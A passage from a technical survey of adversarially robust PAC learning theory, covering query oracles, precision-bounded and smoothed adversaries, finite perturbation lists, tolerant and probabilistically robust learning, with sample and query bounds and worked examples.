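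For monotone conjunctions on 100 bits, 717 examples and 817 queries are enough to reach a robust risk of 0.1 with 90% confidence, for any distribution and any adversary budget. With random examples alone, 363,000 are too few against an adversary who can flip ten bits, even under the uniform distribution.

### Halfspaces with small weights

For halfspaces on bit strings, Gourdeau and colleagues use Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, an efficient online learner that adjusts its weights by multiplying them instead of adding to them. Suppose that the target's weights and bias are integers whose absolute values add up to at most W. Winnow then makes on the order of W² log n mistakes, so the number of queries is on the order of m · W² log n, with a sample size m of order

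(1/ε)(n + min(n, W) · log(W + n) + log(1/δ)).

This sample size comes from counting the halfspaces with total weight W, but Winnow may output halfspaces outside this set. The leave-one-out argument avoids that problem and guarantees an expected risk of ε with on the order of W² log n/ε examples.

The bound is good for a conjunction of a few variables, where W is about twice the number of those variables and irrelevant bits increase only the logarithmic term. It is poor for decision lists, because the usual way to write a 1-decision list as a halfspace doubles the weight at each earlier test. A list of 20 tests therefore has a total weight of about a million.

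Halfspaces on real-valued data have infinite Littlestone dimension, so the general bound is uninformative for them. Without a limit on the adversary's precision, no finite number of queries is enough.

### How many queries are unavoidable

Gourdeau proves a lower bound using the Littlestone dimension restricted to trees whose inputs all lie within distance ρ of the input at the root. If this restricted dimension is d, then on some distribution every robust learner needs at least on the order of d equivalence queries on average.

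The distribution puts all its weight on the input at the top of the tree. The learner must be right throughout the ball around that input, since a single error there gives a robust risk of 1. We choose the target at random from the functions at the bottom of the tree, and the oracle always returns the highest input in the tree on which the hypothesis is wrong. At each level below the top, the next label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the learner has seen. The hypothesis therefore gets that label wrong with probability 1/2, and the expected number of counterexamples is at least (d − 1)/2.

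For conjunctions, the restricted dimension is at least n when the adversary can flip two or more bits, so the 2n in the upper bound is correct up to a constant factor. For halfspaces on bit strings, the restricted dimension is at least n + 1.

Higher accuracy can also require more queries. Suppose the data are spread evenly over 1/ε strings whose balls don't overlap, and the target is a singleton that may lie in any of the balls. The learner may have to check every ball, which takes 1/ε queries, although it will make only one mistake.

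More queries can sometimes make up for fewer examples. If the adversary can flip all n bits, the ball around any example is the whole hypercube, so a learner with one training example can query any point. Gourdeau and colleagues leave open how the number of queries trades off against the number of examples when the adversary can flip fewer bits.

### The Perfect Attack Oracle

A similar oracle exists for the constant-in-the-ball definition. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies learners that don't know what changes the adversary can make. For example, a designer may want a classifier to withstand every change that people can't see, but be unable to list those changes. The learner instead has a Perfect Attack Oracle. Given a classifier h and a labelled example (x, y), the oracle either confirms that h outputs y on every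 permitted altered version of x or returns a permitted altered version z with h(z) ≠ y.

The two oracles can give different answers about the same classifier. Suppose the hypothesis equals the target x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ and the adversary can flip one bit of 111. A local equivalence query confirms the hypothesis, but the Perfect Attack Oracle returns a string such as 011.

A local equivalence query can reveal correct labels that the training data lack. By contrast, the training labels are enough under the constant definition, so the learner needs the oracle only if it doesn't know which changes are possible or if searching through them would take too long.

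If the learner knows the perturbation sets, finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning. But Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner with only a Perfect Attack Oracle can robustly learn exactly the classes with finite Littlestone dimension, which excludes even thresholds on the real line. Their basic algorithm also feeds counterexamples to an online learner, stopping when the oracle finds none for any training example. If the Littlestone dimension is L and some function in the class has zero robust risk, this takes on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples and L times as many queries.

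A second algorithm in the same paper needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on L, but its query bound is exponential in the VC and dual VC dimensions. In 2026, Montasser used bagging to reduce the query bound to a polynomial in those dimensions, multiplied by L.

For every class, some problem requires at least on the order of log log L queries to the Perfect Attack Oracle, even if the learner knows the data distribution. For thresholds, the lower bound is on the order of L. The 2021 paper left open whether every class needs that many queries.

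### Approximating the oracles

Such an oracle requires a perfect attack, which Montasser and colleagues acknowledge is generally intractable even for simple kinds of perturbation. The standard attack algorithms sometimes miss errors. The guarantees above depend on the oracle being correct when it confirms that an example is safe. If it is wrong, the learner keeps a faulty hypothesis.

Gourdeau replies that theorists' oracles always have to be approximated in practice. If we can simulate an adversary that finds points where h and c disagree, it can replace the local equivalence oracle, and the procedure becomes a form of adversarial training. The reply is more convincing for the Perfect Attack Oracle, because an ordinary attack algorithm can check whether it succeeded by comparing h(z) with the known label y. Under the exact definition, someone must also supply the correct label of z. A person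 could do this for many altered photographs. But standard attacks look for changes in the classifier's output, so they would miss altered digits like those of Tramèr and colleagues, whose correct label changes while the output stays the same.

Montasser and colleagues show that a learner can use a fixed, imperfect attack algorithm in place of the perfect oracle. With a number of examples and calls roughly proportional to L, the learner can produce a classifier against which future attacks by that algorithm rarely succeed. The guarantee doesn't extend to a better attacker or one that adapts to the finished classifier.

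A classifier can keep learning after release to handle attackers that change over time. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner sees the altered input and its correct label, and updates its hypothesis. If some function in the class withstands all permitted attacks, the standard optimal algorithm allows at most L successful attacks, whatever the attacker does, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class. This approach could suit a spam filter that runs on a company's own servers, where users report the messages that got through.

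## Adversaries with limited precision and other weaker threats

On real-valued data, an adversary can keep a learner making mistakes forever by presenting points ever closer to the boundary. A threshold function outputs 1 on every number from some point α upwards and 0 below it. If the learner knows only that α lies between 0 and 1, the adversary can present 1/2 and declare the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was. It can do the same at 1/4 or 3/4, then at an odd multiple of 1/8, and so on without end, because some threshold always fits all the answers. But each new point takes one more binary digit to write than the last, and a real attacker cannot supply unlimited digits through a camera or a file format.

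Gourdeau therefore limits the adversary's precision to some distance τ. The adversary may present an altered input z only if h and the target c are each constant on the ball of radius τ around z and disagree there. This ball must also lie within the perturbation ball. Suppose τ = 0.01, the target's threshold is 0.5 and the learner's is 0.53. The two functions disagree from 0.5 up to 0.53, but the adversary may use only points from 0.51 up to 0.52. If the learner's threshold were 0.519, the adversary would have no valid counterexample. The data may still lie anywhere, even on the boundary.

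### Counting mistakes when precision is limited

How many mistakes can this adversary force? Suppose the learner knows only that α lies in an interval of length L. To force a mistake at z, the adversary needs one candidate threshold at or below z − τ, which makes the correct label 1 throughout the small ball, and another above z + τ, which makes it 0. So L must be greater than 2τ. The remaining candidates then lie on one side of the small ball. If z was in the middle, their interval has length (L − 2τ)/2. Working backwards from the last mistake, we find that an adversary can force d mistakes on the interval [0, B] exactly when

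B > 2τ(2ᵈ − 1).

This is certainly true if 2τ · 2ᵈ ≤ B, which gives Gourdeau's formula for the precision-bounded Littlestone dimension:

d = ⌊log₂(B/τ) − 1⌋.

The exact value is one higher if B/(2τ) is below a power of two by less than 1. For B = 1 and τ = 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, the limit is 9 mistakes. The leave-one-out argument for equivalence queries then shows that 899 examples reduce the adversary's expected success rate to 1% for any data distribution.

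For halfspaces, Gourdeau and colleagues use the Perceptron, a classic online algorithm. It starts with all weights at zero. After each mistake, it adds the misclassified point to the weights if the correct label is 1, and subtracts it if the label is −1. Suppose that all inputs, even after an attack, have length at most B, and that the target's boundary passes through the origin. Every counterexample lies at least τ from this boundary, so each update moves the weights at least τ further in the target's direction. It also raises their squared length by at most B², because the old weights had the point on the wrong side. After M mistakes, the length of the weight vector is at least Mτ and at most B√M, so

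M ≤ B²/τ².

An extra constant coordinate handles boundaries that do not pass through the origin and adds at most a factor of four. Gourdeau bounds the number of queries by the sample size times B²/τ². For B = 1 and τ = 2⁻¹⁰, B²/τ² is about a million, compared with 9 for thresholds.

Much of this gap comes from using the Perceptron. The halving algorithm, with the remaining halfspaces measured by volume, would make at most about n · log₂(1 + B/τ) mistakes, or 1,000 for 100 features, because halfspaces very close to the target are never ruled out. But the Perceptron runs much faster, and its bound does not depend on n.

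The sample size in Gourdeau's theorem is of order (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε. The n³ term bounds the VC dimension of the robust loss, the class of functions that output 1 on x if c and h disagree somewhere in the ball around x. The proof writes this condition as a logical formula that begins "there is a change of length at most ρ such that". A general procedure from 1992 eliminates the quantifier "there is", but the resulting formula can contain 10^(Cn²) polynomial inequalities for some constant C. A theorem from 1995 then bounds the VC dimension by the number of parameters, 2n + 2, times a logarithm of order n².

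Gourdeau calls this bound loose, and the same two tools can reduce it to order n. The two halfspaces' outputs depend only on the part of the change that lies in the plane spanned by their weight vectors. The formula therefore needs two unknowns instead of n, and the number of inequalities no longer grows with n.

A learner that satisfies the precision-bounded guarantee can still be easy for a more precise attacker to fool. If the two thresholds differ by just under 0.002, an adversary with τ = 0.001 has no valid counterexample. But with a budget of 0.1 and data uniform between 0 and 1, an attacker with unlimited precision can reach an error from about 20% of inputs, as long as the thresholds are not near the ends of the interval.

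### A finite list of changes

*Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2022) limits the adversary to k possible altered versions of each input, which the learner can inspect during training. The paper models learning as a game in which the learner chooses a classifier and the adversary chooses a version of each example. In each of many rounds, the algorithm shifts weight towards the versions that fooled recent classifiers, then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to fit the weighted examples. The resulting mixture of classifiers does nearly as well as possible against the adversary.

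In the agnostic setting, this takes on the order of (kd + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. The earlier bound grew as 1/ε⁴ and covered only finite classes. With robust ERM, the factor k becomes log k.

For a list of 1,000 rotations and shifts of a photograph, log₂ k is about 10. Even for the roughly 10^3,780 images within 8 color steps of a CIFAR-10 photograph, it is only about 12,600.

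The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who uses a change that isn't on the list. For example, a classifier may be right on a photograph rotated by any whole number of degrees but wrong when the rotation is half a degree. A finer list needs little extra data, since 100 times as many rotations add less than 7 to log₂ k, but checking every entry takes 100 times as long.

### Competing at a slightly larger radius

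Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, start from the observation that people rarely know exactly how large a harmless change can be. They leave the adversary's budget at ρ, but compare the learner with the best function in the class against a slightly larger budget:

risk of h at ρ ≤ lowest risk in the class at (1 + γ)ρ, plus ε.

A learner that meets this condition is safe from any attacker within the original budget, but its benchmark may be much weaker. Suppose the tolerance γ is 0.1, ρ = 0.1, and two equally likely inputs with different labels are 0.21 apart. Some function may be perfectly robust on both at radius 0.1. At radius 0.11, the balls around them overlap, so the benchmark risk is at least 1/2 and the guarantee is almost useless.

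Ashtiani and colleagues analyze a method that practitioners already used. The learner moves each training example to a random nearby point, runs an ordinary learning algorithm once, and then classifies each new input by majority vote over the points around it. They prove that this method can fail without tolerance. With tolerance, it works in the realizable setting, but the number of examples it needs grows as (1 + 1/γ)^O(n) in n dimensions. If the constant in the exponent is 1, this factor is about 26 billion for n = 10 and γ = 0.1. Their second algorithm is more complicated but replaces the factor with n · log(1 + 1/γ), which is about 35 for the same values.

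*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* gives a simple algorithm with a similar bound for the realizable setting. The learner runs robust ERM at the larger radius to get a function f, then labels each point with the majority label that f assigns within distance γρ of it.

The proof uses a finite list of points in the larger ball around x, which the algorithm never has to write down. Suppose the final classifier is wrong at some z within ρ of x. Then f is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z, which lies inside the larger ball. For n = 10 and γ = 0.1, that half is at least one part in 52 billion of the larger ball. If the VC dimension is 10, a list of the order of 10¹² points can include a point from every error region of this size. So f must be wrong on a listed point, and robust ERM controls such errors with a number of examples proportional to log k, where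 k is the number of listed points and log₂ k is only about 40.

Tolerant learning can be impossible without the final vote. The same paper constructs a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even when the perturbation sets are balls and the learner has some tolerance.

### Lines that defeat a proper learner

Proper learning can also fail for a natural class if the perturbation sets are strange enough. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues prove this in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) for halfspaces whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin.

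A small version in the plane uses lines that pass within distance 1 of the origin. We divide a circle of radius 1.02, centred at the origin, into 15 equal arcs and assign one arc to each pair of six inputs. The adversary can turn an input into any point on its five arcs. All inputs have label 0, but every line in the class leaves part of the circle on the side labelled 1. The best lines leave part of only one arc on that side, so they are wrong on the two inputs that share that arc.

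If only four of the six inputs occur, some line is perfectly robust, because it cuts into the arc for the two unused inputs. As in the earlier six-input class, a proper learner whose sample contains only two inputs cannot determine which arc that is. An improper learner can instead output the classifier that is 0 everywhere.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that such perturbation sets are unlikely to occur in practice, and show that tolerance solves the problem for all "regular" classes, in which every point belongs to a ball of fixed size with a single label. Halfspaces are regular. A variant of robust ERM learns any regular class properly, whatever the perturbation sets, with a number of examples proportional to n · d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. In the example, tolerance widens every arc. Once γ, here a fixed distance, exceeds the length of an arc, no line in the class is perfectly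 robust, so the learner need not find one.

The bagging results of 2026 give a sample bound that is linear in the VC dimension, without tolerance or the factor n. Tolerance can still save computation, because with it one run of robust ERM is enough.

### Most changes instead of all

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an input as a failure only if the classifier is wrong on more than a fraction β of perturbations drawn at random, for instance uniformly, from the perturbation set. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the difficulty of adversarial training.

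In the example of Tsipras and colleagues with one strong and 10,000 weak features, accuracy conflicts with robustness because an adversary can shift all the weak features in the same harmful direction. Random shifts remove this conflict. Shifts of up to 0.06 mostly cancel, typically changing the average of the weak features by only about 0.0003. The mean of that average is 0.03, so the accurate classifier remains accurate.

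Robey and colleagues tested whether classifiers on CIFAR-10 were right on 99% of the points in each ball. Their training method beat all the alternatives by six percentage points and took much less computation than adversarial training.

They also state that probabilistically robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the claim. It can't be true of every class if the learner must be proper. The six-input class becomes a counterexample if every function also outputs 0 on the same 1% of each ball, and each function's own two flaws are tiny regions instead of points. With β = 1%, the shared errors are just within the limit, so a function fails on an input exactly when one of its own flaws is in that input's ball. The learner then faces the same problem as before. The difficulty disappears if the learner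 may use a slightly larger β than the functions it is compared with.

The relaxation weakens the guarantee considerably in high dimensions. Suppose that an input with 10,000 features lies 0.024 from a halfspace's boundary, and the perturbation ball has radius 1. Fewer than 1% of the points in the ball are on the wrong side of the boundary, so the input passes a test that requires 99% of them to be on the correct side. Yet an adversary can cross the boundary with a perturbation only 2.4% of the maximum allowed size.

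### Smoothed adversaries

In 2023, Gourdeau proposed an adversary that is stronger than random noise but weaker than one that chooses z freely. It picks a probability distribution on the perturbation ball, but may not make any point more than 1/σ times as likely as under the uniform distribution. With σ = 1, this is uniform noise, and as σ approaches 0, it becomes the ordinary adversary. Haghtalab and colleagues had already studied such smoothed adversaries in online learning. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have analyzed this adversary for exact-in-the-ball risk.

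In a 100-bit version of the two-dictator example, the first two bits are always equal, the target is x₁ and the learner outputs x₂. An adversary that can flip one bit has 101 strings to choose from, and the learner is wrong on two of them. With σ = 1/2, a smoothed adversary therefore succeeds at most 4% of the time, and this bound shrinks as the number of bits n grows. If the adversary can flip up to 50 bits, the learner is wrong on about half of the ball, and the same σ lets the adversary succeed almost every time. In this example, smoothing would remove the impossibility result for a single flip, but not for budgets proportional to n.

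### One small error under each rule

Suppose inputs are single numbers, the budget is 0.1, and the correct label is 1 throughout the ball around x. The classifier h predicts 1 everywhere in the ball except on an interval of length 0.001, which is 0.5% of the ball.

| Adversary or goal | Setting | Does the attack on x succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversary | any change up to 0.1 | yes |
| Limited precision | τ = 0.001 | no, the interval is shorter than 2τ |
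| Finite list | 101 evenly spaced changes | only if a listed change lands in the interval |
| Most changes | β = 1% | it doesn't count |
| Smoothed adversary | σ = 0.1 | at most 5% of the time |
| Tolerant learning | γ = 0.1 | yes against h, but no after a majority vote within 0.01 |

Only the tolerant learner has to repair the error, because its guarantee still covers every change within the original budget. The other guarantees hold only if the attacker is limited as assumed. Some limits are real, such as an ordinary image file allowing only 256 levels for each color value. Rarity is a weaker protection, since an attacker who tries random changes and sees the results would find this interval after about 200 attempts on average.
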